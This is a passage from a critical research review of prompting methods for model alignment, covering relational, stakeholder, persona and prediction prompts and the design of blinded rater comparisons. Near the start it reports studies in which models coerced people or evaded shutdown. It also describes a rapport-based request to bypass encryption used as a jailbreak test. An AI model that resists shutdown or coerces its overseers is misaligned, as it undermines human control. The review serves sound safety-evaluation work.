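Hryszko also reports that the effect depends on private reasoning. In a second run on Gemini, with 100 replies per condition, the trust passage lowered coercion from 42% to 20% when the model had a private scratchpad, and from 42.4% to 35% when it did not. But the evidence for this dependence is weak. The two reductions differ by 14.6 points with a standard error of about 9.4 (p ≈ 0.12). Gemini also used the scratchpad in only 27% of the trust replies, which counts against the claim that it needed one to take the trust passage into account.

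The scratchpads do help show whether a change in a model's language reflects a change in its reasoning. In the relational-ethics experiment, scores for ethical engagement rose from 3.47 to 7.42 out of 10, and scores for protecting relationships rose from 2.65 to 6.94. The models' use of new ethical vocabulary rose from 1.9% to 78.1%, which would let a rater tell which prompt they had received. The author sees this vocabulary as a sign that the models engaged with the framework. In Hryszko's data, however, talk of trust and colleagues in GPT-4o's scratchpads rose from 64% to 86% under the trust passage and to 88% under the distrust passage. Hryszko attributes the rise under distrust to words the model picked up from the prompt, which could also explain much of the ethical language in the relational-ethics experiment.

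### Taking a relational prompt apart

An earlier proposal shows how hard it is to tell which part of a prompt changes a model's behavior when the prompt combines several. Diamond (2025), in *Verified Relational Alignment*, compared a relational system prompt with a conventional one asking the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each held one ten-turn conversation under each prompt. In the sixth turn, Diamond appealed to the rapport built so far and asked for the steps to bypass encryption. Llama complied under the conventional prompt and refused under the relational one. Mistral refused under both.

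The safety result therefore rests on one pair of replies from one model. Diamond held all the conversations, and Claude and Gemini, both credited as collaborators, helped code them. The work has not been peer reviewed. LessWrong's moderators later removed the post from public listings because it broke their policy on text written by language models.

The relational prompt opens by telling the model that it and the user are "cosmic kin", both made of elements from exploding stars. It then asks the model to look for the best counterargument to its own claims. Later, it requires "unwavering refusal" to give instructions for illegal acts, whatever the level of rapport or trust. That rule directly addresses the tactic Diamond used in the sixth turn. The conventional prompt also told the model to refuse such requests, but it did not mention rapport. The rule about rapport could therefore explain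 the difference without the kinship framing.

One commenter made much the same objection, saying the result was not very surprising because adding demands to a system prompt will sometimes prevent unwanted behaviour. The commenter asked what would happen if Diamond replaced the cosmic kinship with some other statement of relatedness, or changed or removed the other parts, and suggested having an experienced jailbreaker attack the prompt. Diamond agreed that these tests were the critical next step, but also maintained that the innovation lay in the "collaborative refusal mechanism" and not in any single component, a claim that only those tests could support.

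Researchers call such tests ablations. The simplest kind removes a sentence, but this also shortens the prompt. Replacing the sentence with another of similar length and tone avoids that problem. Neither method is enough if two sentences have the same effect, because the prompt will still work when either one is missing. Researchers also need to test each part alone. Laukkonen and colleagues did this with three of their four contemplative principles and a related instruction before combining the principles.

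With two suspected ingredients, four prompts cover every combination. Suppose a researcher separates the relational language from the explicit rule and finds these rates of harmful replies:

| | No explicit rule | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 36% | 29% |
| Relational text | 34% | 28% |

On average, the relational text lowers the rate by 1.5 points (2 without the rule, 1 with it), and the rule lowers it by 6.5 points (7 without the relational text, 6 with it). A researcher who compared only the first and last cells would credit the whole 8-point fall to a "relational" prompt. The table would also show if the relational text worked only alongside the rule.

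The same approach would suit the 2026 experiment. One version of the prompt could keep the language of care and worth but describe the model as an outside observer, to test whether participation matters. Another could drop the contrast between care and compliance, which might be limiting the improvement in shutdown evasion. A third could keep the prompt but replace the retrieved material with neutral text of the same length. If all three versions performed as well as the original, the relational theory would explain little of the prompt's effect.

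### Whether a prompt is too shallow to matter

The write-up of the relational-ethics experiment largely accepts the objection that prompting is a shallow way to align a model. The prompt changes what the models do in one context without changing what they are, and work is under way to build the same behaviour more deeply into open models. The write-up defends the prompt on practical grounds, because companies already use system prompts to shape their products and adding relational ethics would be an easy gain for the models that respond well to it.

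That answer is reasonable for a company that has tested its own model, and the test is necessary because five models got worse. The company would also want to know whether one sentence of plain instruction has the same effect.

It fits less well with the author's larger argument that training constraints such as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) are likely to fail as models become more intelligent. System prompts work partly because training teaches models to follow them. Hoscilowicz found that, under the restrictive rule, 24% to 25% of replies were still convergent in the Qwen3 versions without instruction training, compared with 3% to 10% in the versions with it. The author does not propose replacing RLHF, but if that training stopped working, a relational prompt might stop working too.

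The permissive instruction was about as short as the restrictive one, and it produced convergent replies in 60% to 82% of cases. Someone who controls an open model's prompt can therefore steer the model towards resisting shutdown as easily as towards accepting it. Hoscilowicz takes this as evidence that the models have no stable goals of their own.

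## Prompts that name or speak for the people affected

Stakeholder prompts turn attention from the model to the people its answer will affect. Suppose a hospital has one free bed and two candidates: an emergency patient waiting in a corridor, and a surgical patient whose operation the hospital has already postponed twice. The prompt could give any of these instructions:

| Instruction | Example | What a good reply matches |
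|---|---|---|
| Weigh interests | "Recommend who gets the bed, giving both patients' interests equal weight." | The hospital's own priorities |
| Speak as a member | "Answer as a patient whose operation the hospital has postponed twice." | The range of things such patients really say |
| Predict | "How would patients with postponed operations answer this question?" | A survey of those patients |

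Each instruction has its own standard of success, so a study of one says little about the others.

### Weighing interests with a formula

*Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values* (Foster and Rawski, undated manuscript, no journal given) puts Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in charge of an imaginary company. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the model chose one of two to five options that differed in the wage, the price and output, or the spending on benefits to society. Each scenario listed each option's dollar value to shareholders, employees, consumers and society. In one scenario, raising the wage from $8.19 to $11.32 increased the employees' gain from $989 to $2,507 and turned a shareholder profit of $1,486 into a loss of $31. Each reply named an option, so no judge was needed to classify the replies.

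The researchers scored the options with a formula from economics:

U = (θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each W is one group's gain, and each θ is that group's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The exponent ρ sets how easily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another. At ρ = 1, U is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ favour options that share the gains more evenly. Suppose one bed policy is worth 16 units to emergency patients and 1 to surgical patients, and another is worth 8 to each. With equal weights, the first policy scores higher at ρ = 1, by 8.5 to 8. At ρ = 0.5, its score drops to 6.25, while the second policy still scores 8.

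Foster and Rawski assumed that the model would pick option j with probability exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ), where the sum covers all the options. They found the weights and the value of ρ that best explained its choices.

They tried to change those weights in two ways. The implicit method was a system prompt that gave the company's industry and a strategic goal typical of a for-profit, balanced or non-profit organisation. The explicit method fine-tuned the model instead of prompting it, using 10,000 scenarios in which the formula, with chosen weights, had picked the preferred answer.

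| Condition | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company context | 0.339 | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.151 |
| For-profit prompt | 0.573 | 0.414 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Balanced prompt | 0.340 | 0.422 | 0.114 | 0.124 |
| Non-profit prompt | 0.301 | 0.348 | 0.162 | 0.189 |
| Fine-tuned for profit (target 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.730 | 0.268 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Fine-tuned for balance (target 0.25 each) | 0.226 | 0.287 | 0.310 | 0.177 |
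| Fine-tuned as non-profit (target 0, 0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.138 | 0.240 | 0.352 | 0.270 |

One way to compare the methods is by the share of total weight that would have to move between groups to reach the target. For the for-profit company, that share is 66% without company context, 43% with the prompt and 27% after fine-tuning. For the non-profit, it is 34%, 30% and 21%. For the balanced company, it is 22%, 26% and 10%, so the balanced prompt left the model slightly further from equal weights than no company context did. Telling a model in the system prompt that a hospital serves everyone fairly may therefore not make it weigh the hospital's patients equally.

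Most of the for-profit prompt's effect came from reducing the weight on consumers and society. Foster and Rawski also report a non-significant drop in the weight on employees, but their table shows it rising from 0.381 to 0.414.

Problems with the prompts weaken the comparison between the two methods. The scenario text was supposed to give no guidance, but the published example from the condition without context includes the sentence "Our goal is to balance the interests of different stakeholders", which is itself a stakeholder prompt. The published for-profit system prompt ends by telling the model to explain why the option with the highest shareholder return is best, which makes its guidance explicit rather than implicit. The formula also gives no real number when a group makes a loss and ρ is a fraction such as 0.75, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers scored options that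 lose shareholders money.

The biggest omission is a prompt that states the weights. A sentence such as "Count a dollar to each group equally" would have given the prompted model the information that the fine-tuned one received. Without that test, the results can't show whether training was necessary or whether stating the target in the prompt would have been enough.

Fine-tuning on a narrow objective also had an ugly side effect. Foster and Rawski asked each version of the model whether it would divert a trolley towards two tied-up, poorly performing employees to save $10,000 of shareholder profit. The version trained for profit chose to divert it in all 20 replies, and the others never did. However, the replies had almost no randomness, so asking the question 20 times provides little more evidence than asking it once.

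### Limits set by the vendor's training

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a draft from March, argues that a prompt often can't move these priorities as far as an organisation wants, because the vendor's training fixes the range of recommendations a model can give. In Park's hypothetical example, which is close to the hospital's problem, a firm must by law allocate scarce medical resources on clinical criteria, but the model's training against discrimination may keep it from endorsing the choice the law requires.

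Park treats the limit as a budget, κ, for how far the model's probabilities can move from their baseline. If a model recommends option B with probability p₀ under a neutral prompt, where p₀ is at least one half, then making option A the more likely recommendation requires a budget of at least

κ = −½ ln[4p₀(1 − p₀)]

The requirement rises from 0.51 when the model picks B 90% of the time to 1.61 when it picks B 99% of the time, so a firm default should be hard to reverse.

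The experiment used 20 business dilemmas with two options each. Option A served the company's interests, and option B matched the values that vendors say they train for, such as safety and honesty. One dilemma asked whether to keep a supplier whose working conditions were legal but below the company's own standard. Each model answered 50 times with a neutral prompt and 50 times with each of three added pressures: demanding shareholders, imminent bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen A. A reversal means the model preferred B with the neutral prompt but chose it less than half the time under pressure.

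| Model | Dilemmas where B led at baseline | Reversals, shareholder pressure | Reversals, all three pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 10 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19 of 20 | 2 of 19 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The two Llama models share an architecture, and only Instruct has had the later training. Much of the drop in reversals, from 66.7% for Base to 8.8% for Instruct, reflects where the models started, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that this training makes a model rigid. In the dilemmas that counted, Base picked B 58% of the time at baseline and 43% under pressure, which crossed the halfway line, while Instruct went from 92% to 82%. Instruct's odds of picking B moved further, from about 11.5 to 1 down to 4.6 to 1, compared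 with 1.4 to 1 down to 0.75 to 1 for Base. Sampling noise alone could also produce a "reversal" when the baseline rate is 50% or 52%.

The average for Instruct also obscures the fact that one prompt backfired. Park's appendix shows that the bankruptcy sentence lowered how often Instruct chose B to 70%, while the sentence about competitors raised it to 96%.

The commercial models give better evidence of a limit that varies with the vendor and the subject. Neither reversed on any dilemma about physical safety or honesty. On dilemmas about third parties, such as suppliers' workers, GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku in 11%. Both had chosen B in every baseline reply, so the baseline can't explain the difference. This casts doubt on Park's suggestion that an organisation could use baseline replies to predict which recommendations are fixed. In its one reversal, under threat of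 bankruptcy, Claude went from always recommending that long-term contractors become employees to never recommending it.

A second experiment by Park measured stakeholder priorities directly. The two Llama models ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, 50 times each. The base model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%, compared with 28% and 42% for the Instruct model. Training changed which group most often came first, but the rankings remained about as unequal.

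Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem, but this second experiment included no prompt that tried to change the ranking. Foster and Rawski tested such a prompt on the same Llama Instruct model, and the weight it gave shareholders rose from 0.34 to 0.57. The two studies also found different default rankings for that model. It usually ranked customers near the top when it read a written request from each group, but it gave consumers the lowest weight when it chose between options priced in dollars. An organisation that wants to know whose interests a model favours therefore has to test it on the kind of decision it will make.

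### Naming the risk instead of the goal

A more specific instruction may work where a general appeal to good values fails. *CURATE*, a preprint by Alberts, Lupu and colleagues (2024), tested this on ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. In each conversation, the user mentioned a severe allergy, severe phobia, physical constraint or trauma trigger, asked three trivia questions, and then asked about an activity that would be dangerous for them. The benchmark has 337 such cases in each of five scenarios. In some scenarios, the user also mentioned a partner or friends who would love the activity.

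In one comparison, the researchers added "Be helpful and harmless" to the start of the final question. In another, they added a request to consider the user's "personal risks, sensitivities and constraints". Only the second addition significantly improved the results. It directed the model back to the allergy mentioned several turns earlier, whereas "Be helpful and harmless" left the model to work out that the allergy was the relevant harm.

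Llama 3.1 405B judged the replies, including its own. It passed only replies that explicitly acknowledged the user's constraint, and the specific request practically asks for that acknowledgment. Every case also involved a real danger, so the test couldn't detect whether a model had started to warn people about allergies when nothing was at risk.

*CURATe* reports that performance dropped in every model shown as soon as the user mentioned one other person with a conflicting preference, and tended to fall further with each additional person. Mentioning three people with unrelated preferences had a much smaller effect. These results are a reason for caution when listing stakeholders in a prompt. Naming everyone with an opinion about the hospital bed could similarly draw the model's attention away from the patient with the most to lose, unless the prompt also specifies which interests come first.

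### Predicting what people would say

When a model predicts people's answers, researchers can check its predictions against the real ones. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) used 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, work and morality in many countries. They put the questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico.

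Each question came in four versions. One named no country, and the other three opened with "I am from Kenya", "Answer as if you are from Kenya" or "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?", with the country varied. The 21,008 responses work out to one per combination of model, prompt, question and country. A program extracted the answers, without an LLM judge.

The main measure, directional alignment, is the amount by which a prompt moves the model closer to the people surveyed:

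directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

B is the model's answer to the plain question in English, R is its answer under the prompt being tested, and H is the spread of human answers. The distance d runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 40% of people strongly agree with a statement, 40% agree and 20% disagree, on a four-point scale. A model that answers "disagree" is at a distance of 0.40. If a prompt changes its answer to "agree", the distance falls to 0.20 and directional alignment is 0.20. No single answer could bring the distance below 0.20 here, because people gave different answers.

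Coverage is the share of questions that produced a usable answer, leaving out refusals and hedges.

| Model | Plain question | User's country | Persona | Prediction | Coverage, prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 96.3 |

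Prediction did best for every model except Claude, which scored the same with prediction and the persona. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, prediction beat the persona in all 13 combinations of language and country. Gemini's narrow lead over GPT-5.4 means little because Gemini left a fifth of the questions unanswered, so the two averages cover different questions.

Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the third-person wording changes the task. A persona prompt may still produce the model's own opinion, adjusted for a country, whereas a prediction is a claim about other people. This explanation is plausible but untested. Every version also ended with an instruction to choose the option closest to "your view" if unsure, which contradicts a request to predict someone else's. Changing "your view" to "their view" would be easy to test and might raise the prediction scores further.

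The gains are modest. For GPT-5.4, prediction closed about a fifth of the original gap between the model and the people surveyed. The model's answers moved by 0.261 on average but ended up only 0.073 closer to people's answers, so much of the movement was in unhelpful directions or went too far.

The gains were also concentrated in subjects where countries differ in well-known ways. All four models improved most on religion. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict: GPT-5.4 overestimated it in India and missed the unusually high level reported in China. The prompts helped little in Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's predictions were further from the survey than its plain answers. A hospital that asked a model whether patients would trust its reasons for a bed decision would be relying on the models' weakest subject. The study also tested only predictions of national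 averages, and the hospital's patients might differ from those.

### Speaking as a member of a group

In the preprint *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) examined how the wording of a persona changes what a model says on a group's behalf. They took the common formats from 47 earlier papers. A prompt could assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe a third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or present an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about gender and race. It could also state the group in plain words, list it as a labelled category, or only imply it through a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez". Combining these options gave nine types of prompt, each in two phrasings.

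Five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. The researchers counted "marked" words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group of white or male personas. They also measured how much the replies varied within each group.

Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas generally had more marked words and less variety. Black personas kept mentioning resilience and strength, and Middle Eastern personas kept mentioning faith. The stereotype sometimes affected which language the model used. When a prompt written entirely in English explicitly described a Hispanic persona in the third person, a language detector classed 69.5% of Gemma 3 27B's self-descriptions as non-English. It classed none as non-English when the prompt used the interview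 format.

The interview format and the surnames reduced the number of marked words in all five models, but there were exceptions on other measures. For example, with an explicit description, Llama 3.1 8B switched language for Hispanic personas more often in the interview format (12.6%) than with a direct role (8.3%).

Surnames may have produced more varied replies than explicit descriptions partly because each group's 100 replies came from prompts with ten different surnames, whereas an explicit description used the same words every time. Models also sometimes misread surnames, taking ones common among Black Americans to belong to people living in France.

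Fewer marked words do not necessarily make a persona more realistic. Lutz and colleagues work from the principle that self-descriptions should not differ merely because of race or gender. This is a sensible guard against stereotypes, but some people mention their heritage when they describe themselves, and a prompt that removed every such mention would still score well. Similarly, a simulated surgical patient in the hospital who never mentioned the postponed operation would avoid a cliché but omit the relevant concern.

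The survey part of the study is less open to that objection because it compares the models' answers with human ones. The models answered 100 Pew Research Center questions as members of eight of the groups. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the average distance from the real answers was 0.12 when an interview stated the group explicitly and 0.14 when a direct role did so, compared with 0.25 for random answers. With surnames, the distance was 0.14 in every format, so the wording that reduced stereotypes most did not match opinions best.

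The third-person format did not help here either, which limits how far the World Values Survey result generalises. The two studies differ in their models, questions and groups. "Think of a Hispanic woman" is also a weaker cue to predict someone's answer than a direct question about how they would answer.

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers. In 88% of cases, Llama gave one option a probability above 99.9%. It was good at identifying the majority view but gave almost no weight to other views. If 60% of surgical patients would accept another delay and 40% would not, such a model would give the majority's answer almost every time.

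### Viewpoints in risk assessments and health advice

Generated viewpoints are attractive in a risk assessment because they are quick to produce. A hospital planning to change its bed policy, for example, could ask a model what emergency patients, surgical patients and nurses might fear about the change. The list may include real concerns that the managers missed, and invented ones waste little more than the time it takes to read them. But the hospital would need evidence that the list matches what patients think before using it to judge how many object, or how strongly.

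Few of these studies provide that evidence. Foster and Rawski calculated each group's welfare from an economic model, and Park gave each stakeholder a one-sentence request, such as "Avoid local job losses" for communities. Neither study reports asking employees or residents whether those were their interests. In *CURATe*, which comes closest to health advice, the researchers wrote 40 cases, had a language model generate more, and edited the results by hand to make sure each danger was real and each request realistic. But people with severe allergies or post-traumatic stress might have chosen different dangers, or found some of the "considerate" replies patronising.

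Only the two survey comparisons use answers from real members of the groups. Those people had answered the survey questions for another purpose and never saw what the models wrote in their name. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* measured stereotyping with word counts and other automatic comparisons of the text. It warns against using persona prompts to replace survey respondents, even with the better formats, and the same doubt applies to AI personas that act as raters.

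The hospital could check its own list with little effort by asking a group of patients to write down their concerns before they see the model's. The patients could then mark which of the generated concerns they share and which of their own are missing. They would write first because patients who have already read a fluent list may adopt it. Counting invented and missing concerns separately would be more useful than giving one overall rating, since a missing concern could leave a patient at risk without anyone noticing.

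## Blinded human comparison of prompted replies

Many of the results so far depend on an LLM judge, which may reward the style a prompt asks for instead of the intended benefit. People can make the same mistake, especially when they know which prompt produced a reply. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a May 2026 preprint from the University of Oxford, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues did not tell the people scoring the replies which prompt had produced each one.

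### Two outside coders and 180 transcripts

The experiment gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout 15 questions about medicine, law and technology. Each model answered every question under four conditions, which the researchers call scaffolds:

- The default scaffold added no instructions.
- The clarification scaffold told the model to ask for missing information before answering.
- The planning scaffold told it to propose a plan and let the user confirm or change it.
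- The verification scaffold told it to state its uncertainty and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer.

These interaction instructions specify what the model should put in a reply without changing its role, so the results are weak evidence about whether a persona would work. The method carries over to persona prompts more easily than the results do.

Two trained coders from outside the research team scored the transcripts from 0 to 2 on three qualities: handling unclear requests, letting the user steer the process, and helping the user verify the answer. The researchers removed the system prompts, gave each transcript a random ID, and held back the list linking IDs to scaffolds until the coding was finished.

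The rubric changed during coding, although it is described as locked. Its anchors, the written descriptions of each score, had been drafted for rating benchmarks, and the first round of coding exposed three unclear boundaries. In one case, GPT-4o announced three steps and carried them out immediately. One coder gave it a 2 for steerability, while the other gave it a 1 because it never paused for the user's approval. The coders discussed such cases on a call, tightened the anchors, and scored all 180 transcripts again.

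After the second round, kappa ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 for Claude and Llama and from 0.64 to 0.82 for GPT-4o. It was undefined for Llama's steerability because both coders gave every transcript 0. These values probably overstate how well two new coders would agree, since this pair had already scored the same transcripts and discussed some of them. Scoring a fresh batch would have been a better test of the new anchors.

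Where the coders still disagreed, the lower score counted. This rule is easy to apply and avoids another discussion, but it can exaggerate the difference between two prompts. If the coders split between 0 and 1 on many default replies and agreed on 2 for the verification replies, the rule would widen the gap. Averaging the two scores would be fairer to both prompts. The choice hardly matters for Claude, since the coders disagreed about verification on only three of its 60 transcripts.

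The table shows the average verification scores for the 12 questions that left out something the model needed to know. The other three questions were decoys that already contained everything the model needed.

| Model | Default | Clarification | Planning | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

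The verification scaffold raised all 12 of Claude's replies to the top score but did not change GPT-4o's average. Llama scored highest on average with no scaffold, though the differences between its averages could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

Claude's change is far too large to come from quirks in the coding. GPT-4o's lack of change is harder to interpret. Its score of 0.33 is close to the bottom of the scale, although Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the model as saturated. In an example conversation they print from outside the blinded test, GPT-4o under the verification scaffold scores 2 by giving its confidence, its assumptions and several ways to check the answer. In the blinded test, an average of 0.33 means that at most two of the 12 replies scored that high. GPT-4o barely responded to the other two scaffolds either, so it would be worth confirming from the logs that the system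 prompts reached the model.

### Choosing the tasks and collecting the replies

The same approach can test a persona, such as the safety monitor from the opening example, against the control prompt about a librarian who checks catalogue cards. The researcher chooses the tasks before seeing any output, to avoid favouring questions that the persona answers well. A reasonable set might contain 100 ordinary questions, 50 that sound dangerous but aren't, and 50 harmful requests. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) started with 20 pairs of replies for human rating and added 30 more to cover the models and genres evenly, without using quality scores to choose them.

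Both prompts need the same model version, sampling settings and length limit, and the researcher keeps the first reply instead of the best of several. If the model has no randomness setting, alternating between the two prompts guards against an unannounced model update partway through the test.

The comparison also needs a rule for missing replies. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) drops a model from the comparison on any prompt it fails to answer, and acknowledges that this may bias the results. The bias could be serious for a safety monitor, since a refusal may be the effect under test. Refusals therefore stay in the comparison, and only technical failures, such as a lost connection, justify generating a reply again.

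### Keeping the raters blind

What people are told about a model can change how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a preprint by Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), 162 people worked on three tasks with one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. A web page described the model accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who had seen the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had seen the unflattering one. The gap narrowed with use but remained. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the actual model, not the description.

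Those participants chatted with a single model, whereas raters in a blinded comparison usually read two finished replies. A description might matter less when raters can compare the texts directly. But a rater who knows that one reply comes from a "safety monitor" has a similar reason to expect more of it.

The simplest way to blind raters is to leave information that could bias them out of the file. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an outside annotator worked from a form that omitted both the name of the experimental condition and the result of an automatic filter. Telling raters to ignore a visible label is less effective because they can't choose to forget it.

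Raters also shouldn't have seen the replies before rating them. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant put 62 questions to ten models, then rated the 620 replies with the models' names removed. Because the participants had collected the replies themselves, they may have remembered which model wrote the most distinctive ones. The study did usefully have raters practise first on five extra questions, with example replies for every point on the scale. This settles unclear boundaries before the real rating begins, whereas the Oxford coders settled theirs while working on the real transcripts.

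### Order, ties and careless raters

Each rater sees the request and two replies, labelled A and B. For each rater and pair, a computer randomly chooses which prompt's reply appears on the left, so a habit of choosing the left reply doesn't favour either prompt. Each rater should also see the persona's reply on the left about half the time.

Raters need a way to record a tie. *A Consensus-Based Framework* requires strict rankings, so raters with no preference must still choose one reply over the other. Two tie options, "both good" and "both bad", are better than one, because a tie between two dangerous answers means something different from a tie between two helpful ones. The Incremental Instruction study used a five-level scale that also recorded how strong the preference was.

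Several people should rate each pair. If each of three raters independently picks the better reply 70% of the time, their majority picks it about 78% of the time. The gain may be smaller if the raters share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, because their ratings are then not independent. Extra ratings of the same pair also do not increase the number of pairs in the sample. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had three non-experts and four LLM judges compare 150 pairs, and kept the two groups' majority votes separate. Pooling the seven votes would have let four models that agreed with one another outvote all three people.

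Whom to recruit depends on whose opinion the claim is about. A hospital needs patients to judge whether a persona's replies are clear to them, and clinicians to judge whether the advice is safe. Morabito and colleagues recruited US workers through the online platform Prolific and accepted only fluent English speakers with an approval rate of at least 98% and more than 100 completed studies. Their web pages contained a button that people couldn't see but automated agents could click, and hidden keywords that would appear in the chat log if software had read the page. Such traps are important now that raters can ask a chatbot to do the rating.

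Researchers can catch careless raters with gold pairs, where one choice is obviously better. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) included one for each of its five reference layouts, pairing a strong attempt with an empty one. Someone clicking at random between two options has a 3% chance of getting all five right but a 19% chance of missing no more than one, so the pass mark strongly affects how many random clickers get through. An empty reply only catches raters who aren't looking at all, but a fluent reply to the wrong question would also catch those who skim.

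The researcher writes down the pass mark and every other reason for excluding data before collecting any votes. Otherwise, the researcher can unintentionally judge participants careless because they disliked the persona. In Morabito and colleagues' study, the reviewers removed and replaced ten participants before analysing any outcome, and without knowing what they had been told about the model.

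The same document should include the main outcome, the number of pairs and the method for analysing wins and ties. The main outcome might be the share of raters' non-tied votes that go to the safety monitor on the 100 ordinary questions, with harmful completions on the 50 harmful requests reported separately. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend preregistering the hypotheses, exclusions and stopping rule for the larger user study they propose.

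### When a reply reveals its prompt

Even when the system prompt is removed, raters can sometimes infer it from the reply. The Oxford illustration of the verification scaffold has labelled passages for confidence, key assumptions and independent checks, and a coder who had read a few such replies would recognise the next one. This is a limited problem in that study because the rubric scores those passages. It would be a bigger problem if raters were choosing the better of two answers, since a rater who had noticed the pattern could vote based on the scaffold rather than the quality of the answer.

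A reply can reveal its persona prompt to raters by naming the role ("As a safety monitor, I must point out..."), using the role's vocabulary, or following a typical structure, such as giving a risk assessment before every answer. Replies from the librarian control can also reveal their prompt, for example by mentioning catalogues. In the relational-ethics experiment, most replies used the prompt's moral vocabulary, so removing labels would have done very little to blind raters.

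Blinded raters may be able to identify the prompt behind a reply from its tone alone. In *PERSONA* (2026), three experts rated ten personality traits in text from a model whose internal activity the researchers had altered. The experts couldn't see the settings, yet their consensus ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with an LLM judge's scores. The experts and the LLM judge were evidently picking up the same cues from the text.

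*A Consensus-Based Framework* removes identifying cues by stripping formatting and stylistic markers "where possible". That works well enough for a logo or a favourite style of heading, but with a persona, the cue and the benefit may be the same words. Suppose a user asks about mixing two cleaning products and the reply is "As a safety monitor, I must warn you that these release a toxic gas. Open a window first if you have already mixed them." Deleting "As a safety monitor" loses nothing, but deleting all the safety language would remove the warning, which may be the only reason the persona's reply is better.

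Editing the replies changes what the comparison measures, from people's response to everything the prompt does, including its voice, to their response to what is left. If the persona wins 62% of votes before editing and 54% after, the eight-point drop could reflect either people's prejudice in favour of the role or the value of clear warnings that editing removed, and the percentages alone don't show which.

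For a prompt that a company plans to deploy, the comparison of unedited replies is the natural main result, because users will see the replies unedited. A comparison of edited replies can be a second result if the editor applies the same rules to both sets without knowing which prompt produced which. Another person should then check that the editing hasn't removed any fact, warning or refusal. Another option is to add "Do not mention your role" to both prompts and generate new replies. This tests a slightly different persona, but the replies read naturally and the company could use the prompt.

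Researchers can measure how well the blinding worked by asking raters to guess which prompt produced each reply in a sample of pairs. They reveal the two prompts and ask for guesses only after the last vote, since asking earlier would encourage raters to look for clues while voting. Raters can also answer "no idea". If the blinding worked, about half the definite guesses should be correct, so 100 independent guesses would usually include between 40 and 60 correct ones.

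Guessers can score high even when the wording doesn't reveal the prompt. Someone who expects the safety monitor to be better will attribute the better reply to it, so if the persona does improve the replies, these guesses will often be right. Asking guessers to underline any words that revealed the prompt helps to distinguish these guesses from ones based on wording. Using new guessers who haven't voted also helps, since they have no earlier choice to justify.

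Even if replies are shown to leak the persona, the leak may not have changed any votes. Researchers can test for an effect directly by adapting Morabito and colleagues' method of swapping descriptions. They take pairs of replies with the obvious role names removed, label one reply in each pair at random as "written by a safety monitor", and show the pairs to a separate group of raters. If the label raises a reply's share of the votes by ten points regardless of which prompt produced it, then recognising the persona could explain about that much of the persona's lead in the main experiment. If the label makes no difference, the leak probably didn't affect the votes.

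### Separating preference from safety

Suppose a user on a blood thinner asks about taking ibuprofen. One reply says in two sentences that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that a pharmacist can suggest something else. The other opens with sympathy for the pain, explains how both drugs work, and mentions bleeding in the fourth paragraph. Many people might prefer the second reply, although a hurried reader could miss the warning about bleeding, which is the most important part.

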